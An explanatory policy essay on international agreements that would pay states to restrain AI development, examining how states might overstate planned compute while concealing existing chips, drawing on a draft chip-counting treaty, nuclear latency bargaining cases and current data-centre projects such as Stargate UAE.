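# Overstating AI programmes for payment while hiding them from inspection

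## What would an AI agreement pay for, limit and inspect?

A restraint bargain is an agreement in which a state accepts limits on its development of artificial intelligence (AI) in return for something: money, technology, access to AI systems, or security. Researchers have sketched such bargains since at least 2022, usually with the nuclear treaties in mind. Such a bargain gives the state two reasons to misreport its programme. The other side has to offer more to limit a bigger programme, so the state gains if its programme seems bigger than it is. But the limits constrain only what inspectors know about, so the state also gains by hiding part of the programme. How far it can do either depends on what the agreement counts, which in the detailed proposals is mostly computer chips.

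### Why the drafts count chips

A current AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which a computer adjusts repeatedly during a training run until the model does well on its training data. Engineers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual sums and multiplications that the computer performs. Compute is the capacity to perform these operations, and it comes mainly from specialised chips that companies install by the thousand in data centres. A common unit for comparing computing capacity is the H100, a chip from the American company Nvidia. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. They would have needed about six years to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was near the frontier that summer and took roughly 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train.

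Ideally an agreement would limit what AI systems can do, however much compute was used to build them. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) say they would also prefer this in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. (They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours a long halt to progress towards AI that outperforms humans at every cognitive task.) But nobody can predict with confidence what a model will be able to do before it exists, so compute is used as a proxy for capability.

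Chips are a convenient choice because they are expensive physical objects from a narrow supply chain. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC fabricates around 90 per cent of the most advanced processors that go into them, and a single company, ASML, makes the lithography machines this requires. Large collections of chips are also hard to hide. Scher and colleagues estimate that the size and power draw of a data centre with 100,000 H100s would reveal it, and that intelligence services could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about one with 1,000, and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. This should also limit exaggeration to some degree, since a state that claims an enormous data centre needs a building and power supply to match. A claim to many small clusters would be harder to refute from outside.

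### The limits in one draft treaty

Scher and colleagues drafted a full treaty and warned that its numbers are best guesses. The United States and China would lead a coalition that other states could join. Existing AI models could keep running, but the treaty would sort new training runs by size.

| Size of training run | Rule in the draft | Time on sixteen H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No report and no approval | Up to about a week |
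| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report with code and data; American and Chinese inspectors on site must both approve | A week to two years |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned | More than two years |

The right-hand column shows why the draft requires any cluster with more computing capacity than sixteen H100s to be in a facility that the state has declared to the coalition's technical body. A smaller cluster could reach the bottom threshold in a week, but would take impractically long to reach the banned level.

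Each state would have 120 days to find its clusters, move them into declared facilities and hand over a register of the chips' locations, types, quantities and any serial numbers. It would update the register at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Monitors would follow new chips from the factory to the data centre. Inspectors and instruments would check what the chips are doing at the declared facilities.

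The draft allows challenge inspections of suspected sites that are not on any register, modelled on those in the Chemical Weapons Convention. A member state presents its evidence to an executive council, and if the council approves the inspection, the suspected state must open the site within 24 hours. No country would have to accept more than twenty such visits a year. The council is the weak point, because it starts with two members, the United States and China, and approves inspections by consensus, so either could apparently block a visit to its own territory. The draft partly makes up for this by having both countries run independent intelligence efforts and by offering asylum to whistleblowers.

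Thresholds in FLOP also become less effective over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a fixed level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train now would take 10²² in a little over four years, and a state could train it without telling anyone. This is why the draft bans research into more efficient training methods, its most contentious provision, and lets the technical body lower the thresholds.

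Almost all of these measures are meant to find chips that a state has left out, and some would work poorly alongside payments. Under the draft, broken and surplus chips count as working ones until the technical body certifies their destruction, which is sensible if the worry is that a state will write off chips and then hide them. The draft also allows a cap on yearly chip production that leaves room to replace ageing stock. If the parties then used the register as a baseline, the level from which they measure payments or cuts, a state would have good reason to keep broken chips on it.

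### What the state gets in return

The draft contains no cash payment. Its incentives to join are that only members may own large clusters or buy AI chips freely, and that the coalition can add security benefits. States that stay out face export controls, and sanctions if the controls fail.

For a wider menu, the usual reference is a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research centre. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, distinguish three things that leading AI states and companies could share with others:

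- the resources for building AI, such as compute, data and trained people;
- access to finished AI systems;
- the financial proceeds.

In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, the short summary of the same report, Clare, Manning and Dennis give as examples a shared pool of compute modelled on the particle physics laboratory CERN, lower prices for AI services in poorer countries, and a global fund that would buy shares in AI companies and pay out the dividends.

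Most of the interest in benefit sharing concerns development and national independence, and restraint is a side issue. One of the geopolitical motives GovAI lists is that states could make access to the benefits depend on compliance with safety rules. *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) includes restraint in its basic design. Its three pillars are redistribution, technology transfer and the non-proliferation of dangerous capabilities.

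Whether a state gains by overstating its AI programme depends on how the parties set the size of the benefit. If every country that signs and complies gets the same access to the same AI systems, a state with two data centres receives as much as a state with twenty, and neither gains by inflating the count. States have a reason to exaggerate when the benefit is meant as compensation, because a state then receives more the more it gives up. Money is the easiest form of compensation to provide, because a payer can scale it to any claim. Compute is an odd choice, since it adds to the capacity that the agreement limits. Dennis and colleagues warn more generally that sharing resources can spread dangerous capabilities.

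A different argument that cash would fail comes from *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary paper named after the International Atomic Energy Agency. The paper models a technology race between a leader and a laggard. Research progress comes at random, both sides accumulate knowledge, and some discoveries turn out to harm everyone. The side that first reaches a transformative kind of AI gains a great deal, and the other side loses as a result.

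In the model, regular payments can't keep the laggard out of the race. While the laggard stands still, the leader pulls ahead, until the laggard can no longer race effectively and the leader has no reason to keep paying. The laggard can see this coming and turns the deal down at the start. A single large payment up front also fails, because the laggard can take the money and carry on racing. A deal can work if the leader shares some of its other discoveries while the laggard gives up the dangerous line of research. The laggard then keeps pace well enough that its threat to re-enter the race stays real, which gives the leader a reason to keep sharing. The paper compares this to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states that renounce nuclear weapons receive help with civilian nuclear energy.

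Whether such a deal is possible depends on how far the laggard is behind the leader. If ordinary AI advances bring only small benefits, the leader can persuade a laggard to stay out of the race when it is far enough behind. If they bring larger benefits and the prize for coming first is high, the laggard has to be close enough to force the leader to negotiate. In that second case, the laggard would benefit from appearing closer than it is. The basic version of the model rules this out because each side sees everything the other does. Stafford and Trager also show that sharing can still work when neither side can perfectly monitor the other's compliance. That helps with cheating after the deal, but a laggard exaggerating its position before the deal is a separate problem.

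### Why the payer cannot look up the price

A state will accept a restraint agreement only if it values the offer at least as much as the programme it would give up, and the payer does not know how much that is. Suppose a state with a modest programme would stop for at least $2 billion, and a state with a serious one for at least $10 billion. If the payer offers $10 billion, it overpays the modest state by $8 billion. If it offers $2 billion, the serious state, presumably the one it worries about most, refuses. The payer cannot learn which state it faces by asking, because both will claim to have serious programmes.

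Some of the missing information is about capacity, including how many chips the state has, how well its engineers use them and how good its unpublished methods are. Inspectors can at least count the chips. The rest is about intentions, which may leave inspectors nothing to examine. A government that announces a giant data centre for 2029 may plan to build it or may hope to be paid to cancel it, and quite possibly it has not decided.

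A growing number of states can plausibly make such a claim. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026), a study for the American research organisation RAND, starts from the observation that a capability gets cheaper to reproduce once somebody has demonstrated it, because hardware improves, algorithms become more efficient and knowledge spreads. In the study's framework, each actor has a reason to acquire a capability when the value *v* of having it is greater than the cost *c* of acquiring it. As *c* falls, this becomes true for more actors. The gap widens between the number that want the capability and the number that the control regime allows, and enforcement takes more work.

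Sytsma writes about enforcement, so applying the analysis to payment is an inference, though a small one. When a frontier training run costs more than a country could ever spend, nobody will pay that country to abstain. Once the cost has fallen far enough, its threat to build becomes believable, and so does its request for compensation. Claims would be hardest to judge when a state's *v* and *c* are nearly equal, since a small error in either could change the answer to whether it would have built anything. Sytsma finds that export controls and similar tools work on exactly these actors by raising *c*, and that they delay development without guaranteeing permanent containment. Payment would have the same limit, because each year the payer's money would secure restraint from a smaller fraction of the states able to build what it fears.

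### Declarations, and two ways to get them wrong

Since the payer cannot observe the programme directly, an agreement has to begin with a declaration, a state's formal statement of what it owns, does or plans. The register of chips in the draft treaty is one example. Inspectors then have to establish whether the declaration is correct and complete, two terms from nuclear safeguards. It is correct if everything in it is there and matches the state's description, and complete if the state has left out nothing it had to declare.

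Suppose a state declares 40,000 H100s at three data centres, but inspectors visit all three and count 25,000. The declaration fails on correctness, and the missing 15,000 chips are an exaggeration, meaning a claim to more AI capacity, or firmer plans, than the state has. The state also runs 10,000 chips at a fourth site that it never declared. The declaration therefore fails on completeness too, and the omission of this existing capacity is concealment. A payer that compared only the declared total with the true total of 35,000 would find the state 5,000 chips short and might blame sloppy bookkeeping. It would miss that 15,000 of the declared chips do not exist and that 10,000 real ones are not subject to any outside control.

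The two checks also require different work. Inspectors test correctness by visiting the declared sites and counting what is there. To test completeness, they have to search places the declaration doesn't mention, with no natural point at which to stop. Neither check works well for plans, which can also be exaggerated. If a declaration includes a giant data centre planned for 2029, an inspector who visits the site today may find an empty field even if the plan is honest.

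### Where things stand in late 2026

The United States and China are holding limited talks on AI. Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that they held a first AI dialogue in September 2026. Later that week, after President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, both governments announced a standing dialogue and a communication channel for AI incidents. According to *Urgent* (2026), a bulletin from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, the dialogue is for exchanging views on risks and benefits, and the next round is due in November. Wu (2026) judged in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* that the summit had brought no major breakthroughs.

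The two presidents met again in Shenzhen in November. President Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). But Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that both had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, as reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). All 193 member states of the United Nations met in Geneva in the summer for the first session of its Global Dialogue on AI Governance, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US China divide* (2026).

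As the governments have described them, none of these arrangements caps compute, provides for inspections or pays a state to hold back. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the political will for their treaty did not exist, and little about the Shenzhen meeting suggests that this has changed. For now, Washington tries to limit Chinese compute by withholding chips. In the week of the summit, the Commerce Department tightened its restrictions again and extended them to data centres abroad where Chinese firms rent computing power. Bessent said that few orders were coming in for Nvidia's H200, the best chip China can buy under licence, because the Chinese were trying to build their own. If he is right about the reason, an offer of American chips in exchange for restraint would be worth less to Beijing than the drafts assume.

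## Why would a state overstate and hide the same programme?

A state can inflate some statements about its programme and leave things out of others. No single figure can make the programme look both bigger and smaller than it is, but the two misstatements are compatible if they are about different things, made at different times or addressed to different audiences.

The easiest way to do both is to overstate one part of the programme and hide another. A state can exaggerate the data centres it plans to build and hide chips it already has without contradicting itself. Plans are easier to exaggerate because inspectors have nothing to count. The state in the earlier example, which padded its register and kept a secret fourth site, was clumsier because inspectors could find the shortfall by counting.

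A state could also overstate its programme during negotiations, when claiming more chips can raise the price, and then hide chips after signing, when the limits apply. But the payer may have kept records of the earlier claims. If the state shows visitors 100,000 chips in March and registers 80,000 in September, it has to explain the difference, perhaps by claiming that chips broke down or were exported. Exaggerating its plans doesn't create this problem, because plans often change.

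The last possibility is to tell different audiences different things. A state might hint to the payer's diplomats that it has more than it admits, and deny this to the inspectors. That works only while the diplomats and inspectors don't share what they hear. Under the draft treaty, the United States and China would both pay and inspect, so they could hardly avoid sharing it. The deception would be more likely to work if a group of rich states paid and a separate agency inspected.

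If none of the three applies, the payer and the inspectors together ask the state how many working chips it owns today. Suppose the true number is 100,000. If the state answers 120,000, the inspectors will expect to see that many. It will already have to explain a shortfall of 20,000, and every chip it hides will add to that. If it answers 80,000, it can hide 20,000 chips but gets no payment for them. Economists call these countervailing incentives, because the state has reasons both to overstate and to understate the same private fact.

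### A state with 100,000 chips

Suppose a state owns 100,000 advanced chips and actually plans to own 150,000 by 2029. A proposed agreement would freeze its stock at the number it declares on signing and pay it $2,000 for every planned chip it gives up. If the state were honest, it would give up 50,000 chips and receive $100 million. Instead, it declares 80,000 chips, hides the other 20,000, and says it plans to own 500,000. It then appears to give up 420,000 chips and receives $840 million.

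Most of the extra money comes from overstating the planned expansion. Raising the target from 150,000 chips to 500,000 adds $700 million. Hiding 20,000 chips adds only $40 million, because a lower starting point makes the abandoned expansion look slightly larger. The hidden chips are worth more to the state for their computing power than for the extra payment. They would cost about $625 million to replace at the 2025 price of an H100, and no limit constrains them. A thousand of them in one building could finish a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the threshold for the draft treaty's ban, in about twelve days.

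The three statements carry different risks. The declaration is incomplete, but declaring the 80,000 is fairly safe because inspectors who visit will find every one of them.

Hiding the other 20,000 chips is more dangerous. Intelligence services could probably find a single site holding all of them, so the state might spread them over twenty small sites. Scher and colleagues are unsure whether sites of that size would be detected. But each site needs staff who could reveal it, and chips spread this way are hard to combine for one very large training run. If inspectors find even one site, the state could lose its payments, and nobody will trust the rest of its register.

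No inspector can yet refute the state's plan to have 500,000 chips, but the payer can ask about land, electricity contracts and chip orders. The 400,000 additional chips would cost about $12.5 billion, and a state with no visible way to raise the money will have trouble persuading anyone. Hiding 20,000 of its current 100,000 chips makes the plan even harder to believe, because the payer sees a proposal to grow more than sixfold instead of fivefold. The payer could also respond with export controls, in which case the state would get no money and might not get the 50,000 chips it really wanted.

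These incentives depend on the payment rule. If the payer also bought existing chips at replacement cost, hiding 20,000 of them would lose the state $625 million in sales. The state would then hide only the chips it valued above the payer's price, but it would have as much reason as before to inflate its plan.

### The threat to proceed and the promise to stop

A state that offers to cancel a plan for 500,000 chips in return for money is making a kind of threat. In *Playing With Proliferation* (2024), Tristan Volpe, a political scientist at the Naval Postgraduate School, studies the nuclear version, in which states use latency, the ability to build a weapon they have not yet built, to get concessions from the United States. Volpe starts from the American fear of new nuclear powers. A few bombs would let a weak adversary hold off American forces, and an ally with its own bombs might drag the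 United States into a war or prompt its neighbours to arm. A state can therefore ask for something in return for not building a bomb. The United States has reason to agree only if it believes that the state will build one if refused and will not if its demands are met.

The first belief depends on the state's capacity. The hardest part of making a bomb is producing the fissile material, either highly enriched uranium or plutonium. A superpower can ignore threats from a state that can make neither, or cut off the imports that state would need. This changes once the state can enrich uranium or reprocess spent reactor fuel to extract plutonium.

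The same capacity, however, makes the second belief harder to create. If the state is years away from a bomb, a freeze with inspections may be enough, because the other side would have time to respond to cheating. If it is weeks away, Washington will want it to dismantle equipment, give up material and open its sites. Volpe's doctoral dissertation, *Proliferation Persuasion* (2015), adds a domestic obstacle. As a programme matures, its staff learn how to run it, its parts come to depend on one another, and scientists, officers and politicians acquire a stake in it. A leader may then want the deal but be unable to risk the political fight at home.

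Bargaining power therefore rises with nuclear latency at first and then falls. In the NPS Foundation interview *Tristan Volpe, PhD*, Volpe compares the curve to an upside-down U. It peaks roughly when a state first becomes able to produce fissile material.

A state may therefore want to misreport in either direction. It gains by seeming closer to the bomb than it is when it is below the peak, and by seeming easier to stop when it is above, for example by hiding its most advanced work. Volpe argues that because building a bomb is expensive and risky, a state that can get concessions by feigning interest has good reason to do so. Saudi officials have threatened for more than a decade to match Iran's nuclear programme, but the country had taken few concrete steps by 2024. In Volpe's view, plants for making fissile material help separate real programmes from bluffs, because they are too expensive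 and too obvious a target for most bluffers to build.

### The cases behind the theory

American officials had noticed this kind of bargaining by December 1975. By then, Australia, West Germany, Italy and South Korea had all used it to seek military help or defence commitments, and Japan had used it to seek the return of Okinawa. An intelligence study from that month, cited in *Threatening Proliferation* (Volpe, 2018), predicted that some states would "exploit their threshold positions, as much or more than their actual capabilities".

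Volpe presents this as a finding of the Central Intelligence Agency, which slightly overstates its authority. The CIA's *Managing Nuclear Proliferation* (1975) is an essay from one office, with a note that it does not represent the agency's official position. It also lists ten states, including Taiwan and Spain, that could "conceivably" have nuclear explosives by 1985. Only two, South Africa and Pakistan, are known to have built any since. "Conceivably" is a cautious word, but analysts on the other side who already expect the worst help a state that wants to exaggerate.

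For the dissertation, Volpe counted a case only if the state had enrichment or reprocessing technology and explicitly linked its nuclear future to a demand. Seven countries qualified: Italy, West Germany, Japan, Pakistan, North Korea, Libya and Iran. Iraq did not, because Saddam Hussein wanted a bomb and never used the programme as a bargaining chip. Volpe then chose three very different countries, Japan, North Korea and Iran, and compared each with itself at several dates, which holds much about the country constant while the threat and the promise change. *Atomic Leverage* (Volpe, 2017) replaces Iran with South Korea. The 2023 book *Leveraging Latency* adds West Germany to the original three, according to New Books Network's *Tristan A. Volpe, "Leveraging Latency"*.

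The dissertation sorts the main episodes like this:

| | Strong promise to stop | Weak promise to stop |
|---|---|---|
| **Moderate threat** (has begun to acquire the means to make fissile material) | Deal: Italy in the 1960s, West Germany 1969, Japan 1972, North Korea 1994, Libya 2003 | Stalemate: Japan 1964, North Korea 1993, Iran 2005 |
| **Severe threat** (has a bomb's worth or could make it quickly) | Deal at a high cost to the state: Iran 2013 | Sanctions and other pressure: North Korea 2006, Iran 2009 |

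South Korea is missing from the table because it made its threat too early, when it had little more than a plan. In the mid-1970s President Park Chung-hee wanted firmer American security commitments, and had contracts with France for a reactor and a reprocessing plant. Washington warned that it would reconsider the entire security relationship, and Seoul cancelled the French contract. The threat left Park in a worse position than before. A similar Japanese attempt in 1957 also failed because the country's nuclear programme was so undeveloped.

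By the mid-1960s Japan had a reactor running and a reprocessing plant under construction. Its leaders signalled that they might want to keep the nuclear option open, and Prime Minister Sato privately linked the matter to Okinawa. American officials had concluded by 1965 that Japan was unlikely to build a bomb soon, but they worried about what it might do later. Japan obtained stronger security commitments and the return of Okinawa, and joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

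West Germany began pressing the United States in 1963, when West German industry was developing reprocessing. The United States refused to share control of NATO's nuclear forces but gave West Germany a permanent seat on the group that planned for their use. According to the dissertation's dates, West Germany's pilot reprocessing plant did not run until 1971, several years after the country got the seat.

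These two cases are the nearest precedents for a state that wants payment for chips it has not bought. They suggest that a state can gain from a plan before the plant exists, if the plan builds on an industry the other side can see. South Korea depended on imported technology that Washington could block.

North Korea bargained over one nuclear programme while secretly pursuing another. In 1994 it promised to give up its plutonium programme in return for energy aid, and in 2002 it emerged that the country had been pursuing uranium enrichment in breach of that promise. Taiwan bargained and worked in secret at different times, giving in to American demands in the 1970s and briefly resuming secret construction in the late 1980s.

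Iran built its enrichment plant at Natanz in secret and began to bargain with the programme after the plant was exposed in 2002, a strategy that a former spokesman for its negotiators called "turning threats into opportunities". By 2009 the programme was so advanced that Iran faced sanctions when it made only a weak promise. The 2015 nuclear deal required Iran to give up almost two thirds of its working centrifuges and most of its enriched uranium, and to accept unusually intrusive inspections.

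States have certainly bargained over one part of a programme while hiding another. It is less clear whether any of them exaggerated one part while hiding another. North Korea's plutonium plant and Iran's centrifuges were real. Italy is a better example of exaggeration, since the historian Leopoldo Nuti, whom Volpe quotes, found that its government raised the nuclear question without really intending to build a bomb. But Italy's reprocessing plant was not secret. None of these episodes clearly combines an inflated plan with a hidden stock, although a state that succeeded in doing both would have left little record of it.

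Volpe's theory also has weaknesses. Its rule for including cases leaves out most states with little latency, so the rising side of the curve depends heavily on South Korea in the 1970s and Japan in 1957. Whether a promise counts as strong also depends partly on whether Washington found it convincing, which comes close to defining a strong promise as one that worked.

### Would boasting bring in the inspectors?

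One might object that a state with something to hide should not draw attention to itself. Volpe's trade-off gives this objection some force. The bigger the threat, the more the state must offer as proof that it will stop, and inspection is a large part of the proof. A state that claims to be heading for 500,000 chips can expect demands for more access than one heading for 150,000, and with that access inspectors might find the 20,000 it has hidden. Volpe reasons that a state using negotiations as a ruse would be unwilling to accept such exposure. (Refusal is weak evidence taken alone, since Iraq obstructed inspectors after it had destroyed its banned weapons.)

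Overstating a programme attracts attention, and the risk to what the state is hiding depends on where that attention goes. If the payer responds by tracing every chip the state has imported, the boast is a serious mistake. But a payer checking a claim about a future data centre would naturally look at the building site, the electricity company and the bank, none of which leads to a warehouse of chips in another city. In many negotiations the parties are also bargaining over inspectors' access, so the state can set its price before any inspector arrives.

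The payer may also have a better option than inspecting or paying. It can block access to the technology, as the United States did with South Korea, or even use force, as Israel did when it bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007. These methods work best against young programmes, which also have the most to gain from exaggeration. When the payer can use them, exaggeration probably does backfire.

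A payer that suspects a bluff may still pay if it fears the programme enough. Suppose it is 90 per cent sure that the plan for 500,000 chips is a bluff, but expects $20 billion of harm if the plan is real and goes ahead. The expected harm is $2 billion, so paying $840 million still looks sensible. The payer should refuse only if it puts the chance that the plan is real below about 4 per cent. More inspection might bring the estimate down that far, but not if the planned site is still an empty field.

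For nuclear weapons, such probabilities can be roughly estimated from history. Whitlark and Mehta (2019), in *Hedging Our Bets*, count 32 states that have been able to enrich uranium or reprocess plutonium, ten of which acquired nuclear weapons. Washington therefore had good reason to take a state with a working plant seriously. No comparable record exists for states that announce enormous data centres.

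South Korea's second attempt shows that a state sometimes needs to do little to win concessions. In January 2023 President Yoon Suk-yeol suggested that the country might need its own nuclear weapons, though there was no clear sign of a weapons effort. In April the United States agreed to strengthen its security reassurances, and South Korea reaffirmed that it would not build the bomb (Panda and Volpe 2024, *Limited Leverage*). By then South Korea had advanced industry and a mature nuclear energy programme, so such talk was harder to dismiss than in the 1970s.

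There is also some evidence that states benefit from making their programmes visible. In statistical work with Eleonora Mattiacci, Whitlark and Mehta found that the United States is on average more likely to make cooperative overtures to latent states whose programmes are in the open. This could be because friendly states have less to hide. Still, a state could seek the same benefit by showing most of its programme, and the 80,000 declared chips in the example would serve that purpose well.

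The calculation above leaves out the effect on other states. If paying one bluffer encouraged two more, the bill would rise to about $2.5 billion, and the payer would have done better to refuse. Volpe (2017), in *Atomic Inducements*, acknowledges a high risk of this kind while arguing that Washington should buy out its allies' nuclear ambitions. Volpe advises making the offer at the earliest stage, before a country has built anything it would be reluctant to trade away, but at that stage it has also built nothing that would distinguish it from a bluffer. Saudi Arabia, one of Volpe's promising candidates for a buyout, made threats for a decade and built little. A payer that moves early will therefore sometimes pay for nothing, though waiting for proof makes the deal harder to reach.

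### Chips are not plutonium

Volpe's peak occurs where it does because the need for fissile material is a physical obstacle. A state either can produce the material or can't, and a bomb needs a known minimum amount. In a short review of a book by the political scientist Matthew Fuhrmann, Lodgaard explains that Fuhrmann considers a state to have partial latency if it can make grams of the material in a laboratory, and full latency if it can make enough for at least one bomb.

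AI has no such clear line. The draft treaty's thresholds are guesses that would have to change over time, and nothing special happens when a state acquires its hundred-thousandth chip. If there is a level of AI capacity at which bargaining power peaks, neither side knows where it is. That makes it hard to show that a state with 80,000 chips is not close to a dangerous capability. This uncertainty helps a state that exaggerates its programme, and it may also help one that conceals chips, because nobody can say how many hidden chips would matter.

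Building a data centre also reveals less about a state's intentions than building an enrichment plant. An enrichment plant may have a civilian purpose, but few countries need one. A data centre can earn money from ordinary customers, and CNAS (2022), an American security think tank, points out that AI has countless non-military uses. So a state could start building a giant data centre with no intention of training frontier models there, then ask for compensation when it stops. If nobody pays, it can finish the building and rent it out. The expense of construction is therefore much less of a deterrent to bluffing than it is for nuclear programmes.

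The promise to stop also becomes harder to make. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) argues that states need more monitoring to detect violations when a weapon is hard to tell from its civilian counterpart. Biotechnology is a difficult case, since the same fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological agents. An article in War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, places frontier compute between such cases and easier ones. Inspectors can visit a large training cluster, but it is much harder to tell from the outside what it is computing.

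Limits on AI are also easier to reverse than limits on nuclear programmes. Iran agreed to fill the core of its reactor at Arak with concrete, and could not have restored it quickly. A state that moves 20,000 chips from training to running a customer service chatbot could move them back within days. The payer would have to keep monitoring the chips for as long as it wanted the limit to hold, and the state could ask for a new price each time the agreement came up for renewal.

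## Do national AI programmes already show either kind of misstatement?

Some cases resemble overstatement and others resemble concealment. Several governments have backed AI campuses far larger than any now running, and restricted American chips have reached buyers in China. But a plan can fall short without anyone having lied about it, and a company that keeps quiet about its chips may have no duty to declare them. None of the cases below involves a state inflating its AI programme in order to be paid for restraint.

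### The campus in Abu Dhabi

In May 2025, during a visit by President Trump, the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and the United States unveiled plans for an AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) gave its planned size as 5 gigawatts (GW), beginning with a 1 GW data centre. This data centre is called Stargate UAE. The Emirati AI company G42 leads the project, and its partners include the American companies OpenAI, Oracle and Nvidia.

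Eighteen months later, on 23 November 2026, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE*, part of a public database of large data centres, put the working capacity at zero. *UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026) reported in December that the first two buildings were complete. They will provide 200 MW, about 4 per cent of the announced campus's capacity, but according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* they are only now entering commissioning, the testing that comes before normal operation.

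The project's own timetable makes this look less damning. Semafor's *Massive Stargate UAE data center takes shape* (October 2025) reported that the first fifth of the 1 GW site was on schedule to open in 2026, and the builders have come close to meeting that date. Epoch AI expects the full gigawatt around January 2028, or in the third quarter of 2027 if construction goes very well. The near-term claims have held up, and most of the doubt is about the other 4 GW.

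Those 4 GW may no longer be built on a single campus. The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026) carries a Reuters report, based on six unnamed people, that the UAE is revising the plan because of the war with Iran and would probably build a network of data centres across the country instead. G42 replied that work was progressing as planned. Reuters could not establish how far the new plan had got or how it would affect the schedule. If the later phases shrink or are delayed, the war will be enough to explain it.

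The campus's power and chip needs also make the largest figure hard to take at face value. At full size, it could use as much power as a quarter of the UAE's current demand (Zanon, 2026, *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*). It also needs American chips, and Epoch AI cites reports that G42 or Oracle may acquire 100,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year for the site. Washington controls the supply of these chips, so it has a good idea of how fast the campus can grow. This makes it hard for the UAE to exaggerate the programme to Washington, which would also be the payer.

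Even an honest plan of this size would be expensive to buy out. Epoch AI projects that the first gigawatt will hold the equivalent of about 2 million H100s. At the $2,000 per planned chip used in the earlier example, cancelling it in November 2026 would have cost about $4 billion, before any chips were running. The UAE announced the plan to attract partners and move its economy away from oil, and nobody had offered to pay for its cancellation. Such a plan could still become the baseline for a later payment.

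### The American projects

The UAE's project is an offshoot of Stargate, a $500 billion programme of American data centres. President Trump presented Stargate at the White House in January 2025, but private companies are building it, so it is a national programme only in a loose sense. It has progressed much further than the UAE campus, and its plans have also changed.

| Site | Announced capacity | Progress |
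|---|---|---|
| UAE–US AI Campus | 5,000 MW | None running on 23 November 2026; 200 MW entering commissioning in December |
| Abilene, Texas | 1,200 MW | 421 MW on 7 March 2026 |
| Lordstown, Ohio, and Milam County, Texas | 1,500 MW together by 2027 | Lordstown likely to reach 300 MW at most |

The Abilene figure comes from Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026). Four more buildings had their roofs on by that date, but Epoch AI could not confirm that they were operating, and the figure has probably risen since. The comparison also slightly understates the builders' progress, because Epoch AI counts only IT power, the electricity used by the computers, while the announced total includes cooling and other equipment. A state could honestly give either number for the same building, so an agreement that paid by the megawatt would have to specify which one to use.

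Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate where the US sites stand* describes Stargate as more than an ambition, with enough time left to finish by 2029. But OpenAI has pulled out of an expansion at Abilene, and Lordstown has banned future data centres. OpenAI had said that Lordstown and Milam County *could scale* to a combined 1.5 GW. If Lordstown stops at 0.3 GW, Milam County would have to supply the other 1.2 GW. That may not happen, but because OpenAI said only "could", a shortfall would not make its statement false. Much of the overstatement in this industry probably takes this form, where an announcement gives the most that a site might hold and headlines treat it as a forecast.

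### More plans than electricity

The International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, found the same pattern worldwide in its *World Energy Outlook* of November 2026. A Chinese summary, 东方财富网's *国际能源署：数据中心投资激增或使全球电网不堪重负* (2026), reports that in some of the main growth markets, the planned data centres would together need more power than those markets now use at their peak. *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (Morales, 2026) reports that the IEA counted 93 of the largest AI projects, with a projected capacity of around 50 GW.

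If all 93 sites ran at full power all year, they would use roughly 440 terawatt-hours (TWh). Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026) reports that the IEA expects the world's data centres to use roughly 1,000 TWh in 2030, about double what they use now. The 93 sites alone would account for nearly all the expected growth of about 500 TWh, leaving little for thousands of smaller projects. Data centres do not run at full power all the time, and some of these will open after 2030, but the forecast is still hard to reconcile with everyone building what they have announced.

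Britain's 140 proposed data centres could need 50 GW, 5 GW more than the country's current peak demand, according to IET's *IEA warns AI data centre electricity use will triple by 2030*. Britain is clearly not going to double its electricity supply for data centres in a few years, but no single government or company is claiming that all 140 will be built. The total combines proposals from many developers, who compete for scarce grid connections and so have reason to apply early, request plenty of capacity and apply in more than one place. Each application may be reasonable even if the combined demand is impossible to meet.

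A government that wanted to exaggerate could quote such a total. It would be very misleading as a forecast, but a payer would struggle to prove bad faith because the total would be an accurate count of proposals.

Much of the boom is real. Electricity use by AI-focused data centres rose by 50 per cent in 2025, against 17 per cent for data centres as a whole, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. The evidence is weaker for projects further off. Many of the data centres that plan to generate their own power from gas are still at an early stage, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. Agreements to buy power from small nuclear reactors grew from 25 GW at the end of 2024 to 45 GW, but the agreements are conditional.

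### What the trackers can see

Most of the figures for individual sites come from one organisation, Epoch AI. Its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* presents the database as a way to reveal the true capacity of a construction boom, which had been unclear. Epoch's researchers study satellite images, building permits and company disclosures, then use models to estimate a site's power, computing capacity and cost.

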